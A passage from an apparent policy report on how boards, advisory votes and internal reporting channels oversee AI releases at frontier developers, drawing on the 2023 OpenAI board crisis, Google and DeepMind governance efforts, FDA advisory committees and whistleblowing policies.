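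| OpenAI Foundation's mission | Nonprofit's charter and charity law | The Foundation's board, subject to the attorneys general's supervision | Attorneys general; usually the Foundation's directors |
| Duty of oversight | Delaware court decisions | Delaware's courts and legislature | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | State statute | The company, for the framework; the state or Congress, for the duty | The state's attorney general |
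| Framework under the EU Code | AI Act and the voluntary Code | The company, for the framework; EU institutions, for the rules | European Commission |

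## What happened when boards and outside councils used their power?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him four days later. No frontier developer has had a clearer test of a board with full legal authority. Investors could not vote the directors out, and the board needed nobody else's approval to dismiss him. The directors reversed their decision because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor and the supplier of its computers. In the 2010s Google twice promised outsiders a say over AI, and withdrew both offers before anyone could use them.

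### Five days in November

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman on Friday 17 November: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples.

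Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned only the evening before that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Brockman resigned that night. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff, including their unvested shares, would cost about $25 billion.

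On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter warning that they might move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed when Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported on the letter that day, and later press counts passed 700 out of about 770. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

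The other three directors held three of the four remaining votes and could legally have refused to bring Altman back, but on Tuesday they agreed. Sutskever also supported his return, and told the jury in Musk's case that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reported.

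Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. The old directors still gained something, since Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and the new directors commissioned an outside review of the affair.

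### What testimony and documents have corrected

Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", Fortune (2023) reported. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* soon afterwards that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. Their accounts differ from much early commentary, which described the dismissal as a fight between people who wanted to build AI slowly and people who wanted to sell it quickly.

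The testimony suggests that the two were hard to separate. Toner and McCauley said under oath that they learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman said ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch.

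McCauley also described resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A board that depends on the chief executive for information can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe him, even when it doesn't object to any particular model.

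The directors' evidence was thinner than their announcement implied. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and sent it to them by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". In his October 2025 deposition, published on a forum as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One section concerned the disputed safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer at the centre of that dispute and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

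OpenAI had announced that Altman's dismissal followed "a deliberative review process". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the outside review, which involved dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. In a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam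 Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

This account is as much the company's as an outsider's. OpenAI published only the summary, and Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review and owed their seats to the settlement that restored him. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. "Did not mandate removal" is also a low standard, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it had to.

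Microsoft's part also looks larger than it did in 2023, when the press stressed that investors had no power over OpenAI's board. Investors had no votes over the board, but since 2019 Microsoft had held a right to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. These needed consent from a majority of the investors, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. OpenAI's internal memo on the deal did not list dismissing the chief executive among its examples of such decisions.

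While Altman was negotiating his return, he asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the candidates had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem.

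Musk's side selected many of these exhibits to support its case. The jury rejected his claims as filed too late, so the trial did not settle whose account of the dismissal is right.

### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors controlled OpenAI but could not keep what made it valuable. Its employees could resign at any time, and Microsoft could pay their salaries. Microsoft also had the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Employees who moved there could have resumed much of their work within a few months. The directors would have kept OpenAI's name, charter and models, but with few people left to improve the models.

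Each of these points made the others worse for the board. Without Microsoft's offer, several hundred people would have had to find jobs separately, and some would probably have stayed. Without the staff, Microsoft's computers and licence would have been much less useful. The crisis also put in doubt an upcoming sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Once staff threatened to leave, OpenAI's board had little leverage unless it was prepared to lose the company. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A charity for the safe development of AI might indeed prefer no company to a dangerous one, but Sutskever testified that he could imagine agreeing only in extreme circumstances, and these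 were not among them.

The directors looked for other management. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, which he opposed. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that he could not name. Microsoft's right to approve mergers would have been an obvious obstacle.

The directors also failed to win over employees, partly because they barely explained their decision. Nadella said he never received a specific explanation beyond the phrase about candour. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. The directors had a memo full of allegations but did not share it, and Murati, its main source, was publicly asking for Altman's return.

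The OpenAI staff's letter threatening to leave was the most effective collective action by employees in the history of frontier AI, and it was aimed at the board that was supposed to protect the public from the company. The staff had no union and no formal vote. Their letter does not show that they thought safety unimportant. According to a trial report on Sarkariforms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If other signatories reasoned as she did, they threatened to leave without wanting to.

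### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to get similar protection in writing before any crisis. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board and reportedly also agreed to bar military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2019, Hal Hodson described in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* a confidential contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the ethics board rather than Google would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

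On paper, this was an unusual concession from a buyer. But Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether it met or what it decided. The board also could not use its main power until someone judged that a particular event had occurred, and that event might be decades away.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had proposed one used by nonprofit groups, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. Olson wrote that a board mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the laboratory's work. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind.

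DeepMind's founders had sold their shares and could not take the laboratory back. It lost nearly £500 million in 2019 and relied on Google for money and computers. The founders could have resigned together, and a rival might have hired them, but they don't appear to have publicly threatened to do so. Google could therefore refuse with little risk.

### Google's outside council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. The company announced it on 26 March 2019, with eight members from universities, business and public life. They were to meet four times that year, discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and publish a summary. Google did not promise to follow their advice or to wait for it before releasing a product.

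More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others criticised the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google told Kelsey Piper of Vox that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board".

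The council never met, so nobody learned whether Google would have listened to it. Piper doubted that unpaid members could have understood everything Google was doing in four meetings. The petition succeeded with the support of only about 2% of the workforce, whereas OpenAI's staff needed to threaten a mass departure. Google lost very little by giving up a council that could only advise.

### The cases compared

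| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | DeepMind's ethics board and separation plan | Google's advisory council, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Full power to dismiss the chief executive | Contractual control of a future technology; no separate company | None over decisions |
| Access to information | Through management, and one executive's screenshots | Never disclosed | Four planned meetings |
| Control of resources | Legal control of the company, but none over where staff went or Microsoft's computers | None; Google owned and funded the laboratory | None |
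| Public explanation | One phrase about candour | None until journalists obtained the details | A public launch, then a short statement |
| How it ended | Reversed in four days | Google ended the talks in 2021 | Google dissolved it after nine days |

All three cases support the view that a body can't hold out for long against the people it depends on for money, staff and computers. But all three are well-known failures, and a board that quietly persuaded a chief executive to postpone a launch might leave no public trace, so these cases don't establish how often such bodies lose.

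The value of public explanation is less certain. Secrecy hurt OpenAI's directors, and it left DeepMind's founders without outside allies who could say that Google had broken a promise. But Google publicly named its council's members, and the protest began in response to those names.

Only the OpenAI case suggests that employees will side with a chief executive against the board, and employees elsewhere might not. OpenAI's staff had a popular leader, a valuable share sale ahead of them and, that same week, an offer of jobs for all of them from Microsoft. It is also uncertain whether better preparation would have made the dismissal last. Sutskever and Nadella both blamed the directors' inexperience (Nadella called their handling of it "amateur city"). A documented case for the dismissal might have won over some of the staff, but Microsoft's offer would still have stood.

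OpenAI's directors also dismissed a chief executive, which is a much bigger step than holding back a model. A delayed launch would hurt employees far less than the collapse of their company, so fewer would have reason to leave over it. An order from OpenAI's present safety committee to halt a release could therefore stand even though the dismissal was reversed. Anthropic's trustees are more vulnerable to a repeat of 2023, because if the chief executive will not give way, their last resort is to have their directors dismiss him.

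## What can an advisory vote achieve?

In an advisory vote on a release, a defined group of safety staff would answer a question such as "Should the company launch this model next week?" The chief executive could launch the model regardless of the result.

No frontier developer appears to hold advisory staff votes on releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by an AI safety nonprofit, sets out who decided on releases as of June 2026 and lists no staff vote at any of them. Meta, which did not name its decision-makers in 2025, had since given the decision to its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk. xAI's framework did not make clear who decides, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations but no vote.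 xAI planned to publish an employee survey, but about important future developments in AI, not about whether to release a particular model. Any of these companies could still poll its staff privately.

Executives can hear objections without a vote, as OpenAI's did before they held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* describes a November 2026 Axios report, which cited more than two dozen sources, that staff at the two companies considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Some of these insiders wanted new training to stop. Outsiders cannot tell whether they represent most of the safety staff or a small minority. The chief executives may not know either, but they could find out by holding a vote.

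### The FDA's expert committees

The closest well-studied case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Before a difficult decision, it can convene a committee of outside experts and some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committee usually votes in public, and the agency can disagree with it.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether to approve a new drug. They favoured approval 149 times, opposed it 66 times and tied four times. The FDA then acted as follows:

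| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 | Median time to approval, if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) | 74 days |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 700 days |

The third column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

The one-year figures better measure how often the FDA overrules its advisers, because a drug approved several years after a negative vote may have been tested in new trials. The FDA went against a negative vote about one time in eight by these figures. When it approved a drug later on new evidence, it usually did so without asking the committee to review that evidence. Six drugs did get a second vote after a negative first one, and the committee backed all six, as did the FDA.

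Across all types of decision, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. Earlier studies found somewhat more disagreement. The agency departed from its advisers' votes on new drugs 28% of the time between 1997 and 2006, and from votes of all types 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. When they disagreed in the later period, the agency was more often the more cautious of the two.

A safety committee at an AI company would mostly ask for safeguards. The FDA's committees also vote on safety measures, such as warnings on a drug's label, and the FDA followed 23 of 26 such votes. In the other three, the advisers wanted a restriction and the agency declined to impose it.

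None of these rates shows how many decisions the votes changed. Daval and colleagues noted that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, or the advisers may be good at predicting what the agency was going to do anyway. The FDA might also organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 research review, suggests that the agency uses committees to give its decisions public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal.

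The best-known reversal concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee voted almost unanimously that the evidence did not show it worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain. The committee had not voted on whether that reduction was enough to justify approval. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the 2023 study. The vote gave critics a public record to cite against the FDA, and the agency's reputation suffered.

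An agency can also avoid a negative vote by not holding a vote at all. The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half to 6%. Meetings are expensive to prepare and the pandemic disrupted the agency's work, so the FDA may not have been avoiding votes deliberately. But an AI company that could choose when to hold a vote would have an obvious reason not to hold one on the launches that most worried its staff.

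AI companies probably wouldn't follow advisory votes as often as the FDA does. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves, and nobody can sell them until it acts, so it can wait when it has doubts. An AI company loses revenue every week its chief executive delays a release. A developer is also unlikely to spend 700 days gathering new evidence about a model that competitors will have overtaken by then.

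### What shareholders' advisory votes have done

Research on executive pay gives a better idea of cause and effect. In many countries, shareholders of listed companies vote regularly on what the top executives earn, and in the United States the result doesn't bind the board. *Say Pays!* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) compares American companies where shareholders narrowly approved introducing such a vote with companies where they narrowly rejected it. Chance largely determines whether a very close proposal passes, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the pay vote itself.

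Companies that adopted an advisory vote on executive pay gained about 5% in market value and became more profitable in the long run, though the level and structure of that pay changed little. The prospect of a regular vote seems to have led managers to run the company better. A staff vote on releases might similarly lead managers to prepare launches more carefully, even if it never reversed one.

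Britain made shareholder votes on executive pay compulsory in 2002. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2013) found that companies often responded to a bad result by removing the terms investors had criticised, such as generous payoffs for executives who had failed.

Shareholders can follow up an advisory vote by voting against directors or selling their shares. Safety staff mostly can't remove directors, but they can resign. The letter OpenAI's employees signed in November 2023 was in effect an advisory vote with a threat of resignation, and the board gave in within two days. A vote by employees the company could easily replace would have much less influence.

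Shareholders have also voted on proposals about AI. In 2023 and 2024 the activist investor Arjuna Capital led proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet that asked for reports on how generative AI spreads misinformation. The Microsoft proposal won 21% of the vote in December 2023, according to Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*. The boards of Meta and Alphabet opposed the proposals at their companies, arguing that existing safeguards and reporting were enough, and both proposals failed.

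The shareholder proposals had almost no chance of passing, because the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes. If founders have 51 of every 100 votes and oppose a proposal that gets 20, it loses 80 to 20 but wins 41% of the votes they don't control (20 of 49). Directors have to do this subtraction to find out what other investors think, and newspaper readers rarely will. The same would apply to a shareholder proposal at Anthropic, where the founders now control most of the general vote.

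These proposals asked only for reports. Even a majority would not have given shareholders a say over the release of a model.

### When nine votes are better than one

A vote can also help a chief executive who sincerely wants to know whether a model is dangerous. Suppose nine members of the safety staff vote on this, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

The majority is right if at least five of the nine members are. There are 126 ways to choose five from nine, so the probability that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17%. Adding the probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine gives a total of about 90%. The group is therefore wrong only a third as often as any one member. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its members when each is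 wrong more often than right. If each member were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because nobody had seen that kind of danger before, the majority would be right 27% of the time.

Independent votes are hard to get. If all nine voters rely on the same test, and that test is right 70% of the time, they will always vote 9–0 and be right 70% of the time. The vote is then no more accurate than the test alone, but it makes the result look more certain than it is.

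Real committees fall in between. Suppose all nine members rely on the same report. It is misleading 20% of the time, and then all nine are wrong. Otherwise, each member has an independent 87.5% chance of being right. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Another hundred voters wouldn't raise this above 80%, because they would all have read the same report. If safety staff at an AI company mostly judge a model by a single set of test results, a second team with its own tests would improve the vote more than extra voters would.

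Management can do more damage by choosing the voters. Suppose three of the nine are loyal managers who always vote for release. If the model is dangerous, five of the other six must vote against it, and the chance of a majority against the launch falls from 90% to 42%. If the model is safe, the same committee is right 99% of the time, because the managers' three votes are always correct. If most models are safe, such a committee will build up an excellent record before it votes to release a dangerous one.

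Fear has a similar effect. Suppose the committee has no loyalists but the ballot is open, and three in ten of the members who think the model is dangerous vote for release to protect their jobs. Each member now has a 49% chance of voting against a dangerous model, so the committee opposes it slightly less than half the time.

The three-in-ten figure is invented, but the fear is plausible. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation. They later wrote that they worried former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers dispute OpenAI's claim that they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the researchers may hesitate to vote against a launch.

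### How to design a staff vote

A company that wanted a useful vote would first have to decide who takes part. A small group can read all the evidence, including material too sensitive to share widely, but management can more easily choose its members or guess how each of them voted. A ballot of several hundred technical staff is harder to manipulate, though many of them would be judging from a summary. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FDA adds temporary voting members to its committees for particular meetings because of their expertise. An AI company could similarly add a virologist for a vote on biological risk. But an executive who wants the launch would gain some influence over the result by picking the virologist, so it would be better for the board's safety committee to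 choose.

Secret ballots protect voters from retaliation, although a 9–0 result still reveals how everybody voted. They also make it harder to ask voters for their reasons, which may be more useful to the chief executive than the count. The FDA's advisers vote first and then explain their votes in public, which they can do safely because they don't work for the company whose drug they are judging. Employees could vote secretly and submit unsigned reasons with their ballots, but in a small team colleagues might recognise who wrote them.

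The wording of the question matters too. FDA advisers voted that approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib should wait for the results of clinical trials, and the agency learned much more from this than it would have from a plain "no". A yes-or-no question can also hide doubt. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* reviews transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for advisers who struggled to choose between the two answers. AI staff could instead estimate the probability that a launch would cause severe harm, and say which further test would change their minds most. Nine estimates of 10% would call for a different response from one of 90% and eight of zero, although both sets average 10%.

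Publication would let outsiders check what the vote achieves. Daval and colleagues could calculate how often the FDA overrules its advisers only because the agency publishes its minutes, and nobody can do the same for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The company would need to commit to publication before it knows the result, or it would be tempted to announce the favourable votes and keep the others private. Even the FDA, which has to hold its meetings in public, cites supportive votes to bolster its credibility. But staff who expect headlines about a negative vote may soften their answers to protect the company, or exaggerate their concerns to embarrass it.

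Finally, the company could require the chief executive to answer a negative vote in writing. He would have to address the main objections, say what evidence he found more convincing, and send his answer and the tally to the board before the launch. He wouldn't have to change his mind, but directors would learn of the disagreement without having to ask, and the objection would be in the board's formal papers if shareholders later sued. Of all these choices, a duty to answer probably adds most to the vote's influence, provided the company must hold a vote on every model above a certain risk level.

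### Should advisers have a veto?

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would turn the group's advice into a veto. A good argument for this is that a chief executive under commercial pressure is most likely to reject advice when following it would cost the company the most. A carefully considered written answer from leadership is also no help if the launch then causes an irreversible disaster.

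The usual objection to giving staff a veto is that they would block too many launches, since they would be blamed for a dangerous one but get little credit for a profitable one. A less obvious objection is that a veto affects who gets the job, because executives who know that an adviser can stop a launch will look harder for someone who won't. A developer may then have to choose between a compliant adviser with a veto and a more perceptive or independent one without it.

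Suppose the compliant adviser, who has a veto, notices 30% of dangerous models and blocks them all, while the independent adviser, who has only an advisory vote, notices 80% and persuades the chief executive half the time. The independent adviser then stops 40% of dangerous models, more than the compliant one. But if the chief executive listens only a third of the time, the independent adviser stops about 27%, and the compliant adviser with a veto does slightly better. The argument therefore depends on how open the chief executive is to persuasion. Advisers have the least influence over the executives who most need to be stopped.

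It also assumes that the executives choose the adviser. At OpenAI they do, so if the company gave the Safety Advisory Group a veto and changed nothing else, the executives would have a strong reason to appoint more agreeable members. The Institute's proposal would work better if only the board's safety committee could appoint and remove the group's members. Even then, the board could withdraw the veto unless the company put it in its charter or in a contract with someone willing to enforce it.

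Anthropic has tried a narrower version, though not for staff. Under the policy in force at the end of April 2026, management normally informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after it had approved a Risk Report. But if a major reason for going ahead was that Anthropic's model added little to the danger from competitors' models, both the board and the trust had to approve the report explicitly. The trustees could then hold up a decision by withholding approval, though they usually had no power over individual launches. The condition covers an argument that is especially tempting to a company in a race, but management writes the report and so has some control over whether that argument plays a major role in it.

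A company could also give a negative staff vote a limited effect. For example, if two-thirds of the safety staff opposed a launch, the company could delay it for 14 days while the board's safety committee reviewed the evidence. The committee would then have to approve or refuse the launch. Because the staff could not block a model indefinitely, executives would have less reason to fill the group with compliant people. The chief executive would still have to wait until someone with the power to stop the launch had read the objections.

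## How can an employee put a safety objection on record?

Employees at OpenAI or Anthropic can report a safety problem in writing, including anonymously. But neither company appears to have published a procedure that entitles them to a reasoned answer when they simply think a decision is wrong. The companies' channels work best for reports that somebody broke a rule. The US nuclear regulator, NASA and the State Department all have procedures for professional disagreement too.

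### Breach and disagreement

If a tester says her colleagues skipped a biology test that the company's safety framework requires, she is reporting a breach. An investigator can check this by comparing the framework with the test records. But if she agrees that they ran every required test and thinks they gave up too early on getting dangerous answers out of the model, she is recording a disagreement. Someone with expertise then has to weigh the evidence again, because the records aren't enough to resolve it.

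The first tester mainly needs an investigator who doesn't work for the people she accuses, and protection from those people. The second needs a reply to her arguments, and she needs the people who approve the launch to read her objection. Anonymity helps her less, because if only three people ran the test, her arguments will probably reveal who she is.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates reports of misconduct, which includes breaches of law or company policy, from "AI Safety Concerns". An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in a launch process and new risks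 from a model's capabilities.

A researcher can therefore use the second category to object to a launch that broke no rule. OpenAI encourages her to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. But she can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 to take reports around the clock, including anonymous ones (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can reply through the line without learning her name.

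The next step depends on the category. In a misconduct case, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether somebody broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

When the concern is about safety, Compliance consults subject-matter experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the matter. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and promises only to follow up with the employee and tell her when it is over.

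The reviewers therefore examine how colleagues made a decision more than whether it was correct. If the second tester told a launch meeting that the biology tests were too weak, and everyone listened and disagreed, Compliance could close her case at once. OpenAI asks staff in her position to consider whether colleagues acted with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is fair, because no company can reopen every decision that someone opposed. But the policy doesn't entitle her to a written reply on the merits or require that her objection reach the person who approves the launch.

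The 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate any reported noncompliance. The policy lists noncompliance with that framework as an example of an AI Safety Concern, a category that gets no formal investigation. A violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional, so a report that a team skipped a required test by mistake might never reach an investigator. OpenAI may still investigate such reports in practice.

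An OpenAI employee who objects at least has a right to a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so she can dispute the actual findings. But the framework sets no deadline for the summary, so it may arrive after the launch.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic describes three internal channels on its website: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns.

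Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and directors, but research partners such as outside evaluators can apparently use the channel too. Their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Reports about Kaplan go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a director.

If Kaplan and the chief executive still decide together whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, an employee who reports that a launch broke the policy may be reporting to one of the two people who approved it. An employee who suspects this should say that her report concerns the officer's own conduct.

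The anonymous channel is of little use for raising a disagreement. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, so a researcher who finds its justification for a risky launch unconvincing has no breach to report. She could post her objection in the general forum, and colleagues may well answer it, but Anthropic doesn't mention a duty to reply in its description of the forum.

As of late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies for raising concerns, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Since that month, California law has required large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, so staff at these companies may have one that outsiders cannot examine.

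| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, breach of scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | All personnel, including contractors | All personnel, including contractors | Employees, directors and apparently research partners |
| What counts | Breaches of law or policy; workplace dangers | Any good-faith concern about harm from OpenAI's AI | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
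| Anonymous? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives it | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and others | Compliance, with subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
| Does the board see it? | Audit Committee, in some cases | SSC, if Compliance escalates it | The president is a director; otherwise unclear |
| Is an answer owed? | An update and, within limits, the outcome | Notice that the review is over | Unclear |

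### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed its call. The text of the call, *AI Companies*, argues that outsiders cannot tell whether a reporting channel is safe if they cannot read its rules, and that such rules contain no trade secrets. The Information reported that one company AIWI contacted, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Executives worry that staff could leak real secrets and call it whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but this concerns what staff may disclose, not whether companies should publish the rules.

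AIWI grades companies' transparency on three levels. A company at level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. At level 1 it publishes the policy, and at level 2 it also publishes results, such as the number of reports and how many people left the company after making one. OpenAI reached level 1 in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, and Anthropic followed with its partial policy. No developer had reached level 2 in AIWI's ratings, which predate Anthropic's publication.

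These levels measure only openness. AIWI also assessed the content of OpenAI's 2026 policy and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. It found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no way to appeal and no direct route to the SSC for employees who disagree with an outcome. It also could not tell how independent the Compliance team is, or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation. The assessment was preliminary, and AIWI had discussed its criticisms of the earlier policy with OpenAI's leadership. *Call on AI Companies*, a forum post about the campaign, notes that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index includes a second framework for rating the quality of these policies.

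Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed from frontier developers did not know or understand their company's system for raising concerns. One anonymous respondent to AIWI's survey expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who distrust their employer may be more likely to answer such a survey.

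Their fear has some support from other industries. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. About 75% of successful whistleblowers there had first reported internally, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation (95 ÷ 75 compared with 5 ÷ 25), but the populations differ somewhat. An employer can also only punish somebody it knows about, which is a good argument for anonymous channels. Employees with a professional disagreement are more exposed, because they usually have to argue under their own names.

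### How nuclear regulators disagree

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. As its procedures stood in the early 2020s, its staff could formally object both before and after the agency took a position. The non-concurrence process, in the NRC's Management Directive 10.158, is for documents that the agency has not yet issued:

1. An engineer receives a draft for her agreement, such as a finding that a plant's repair is adequate. She declines to agree and writes her reasons on a standard form.
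2. Her supervisor adds comments.
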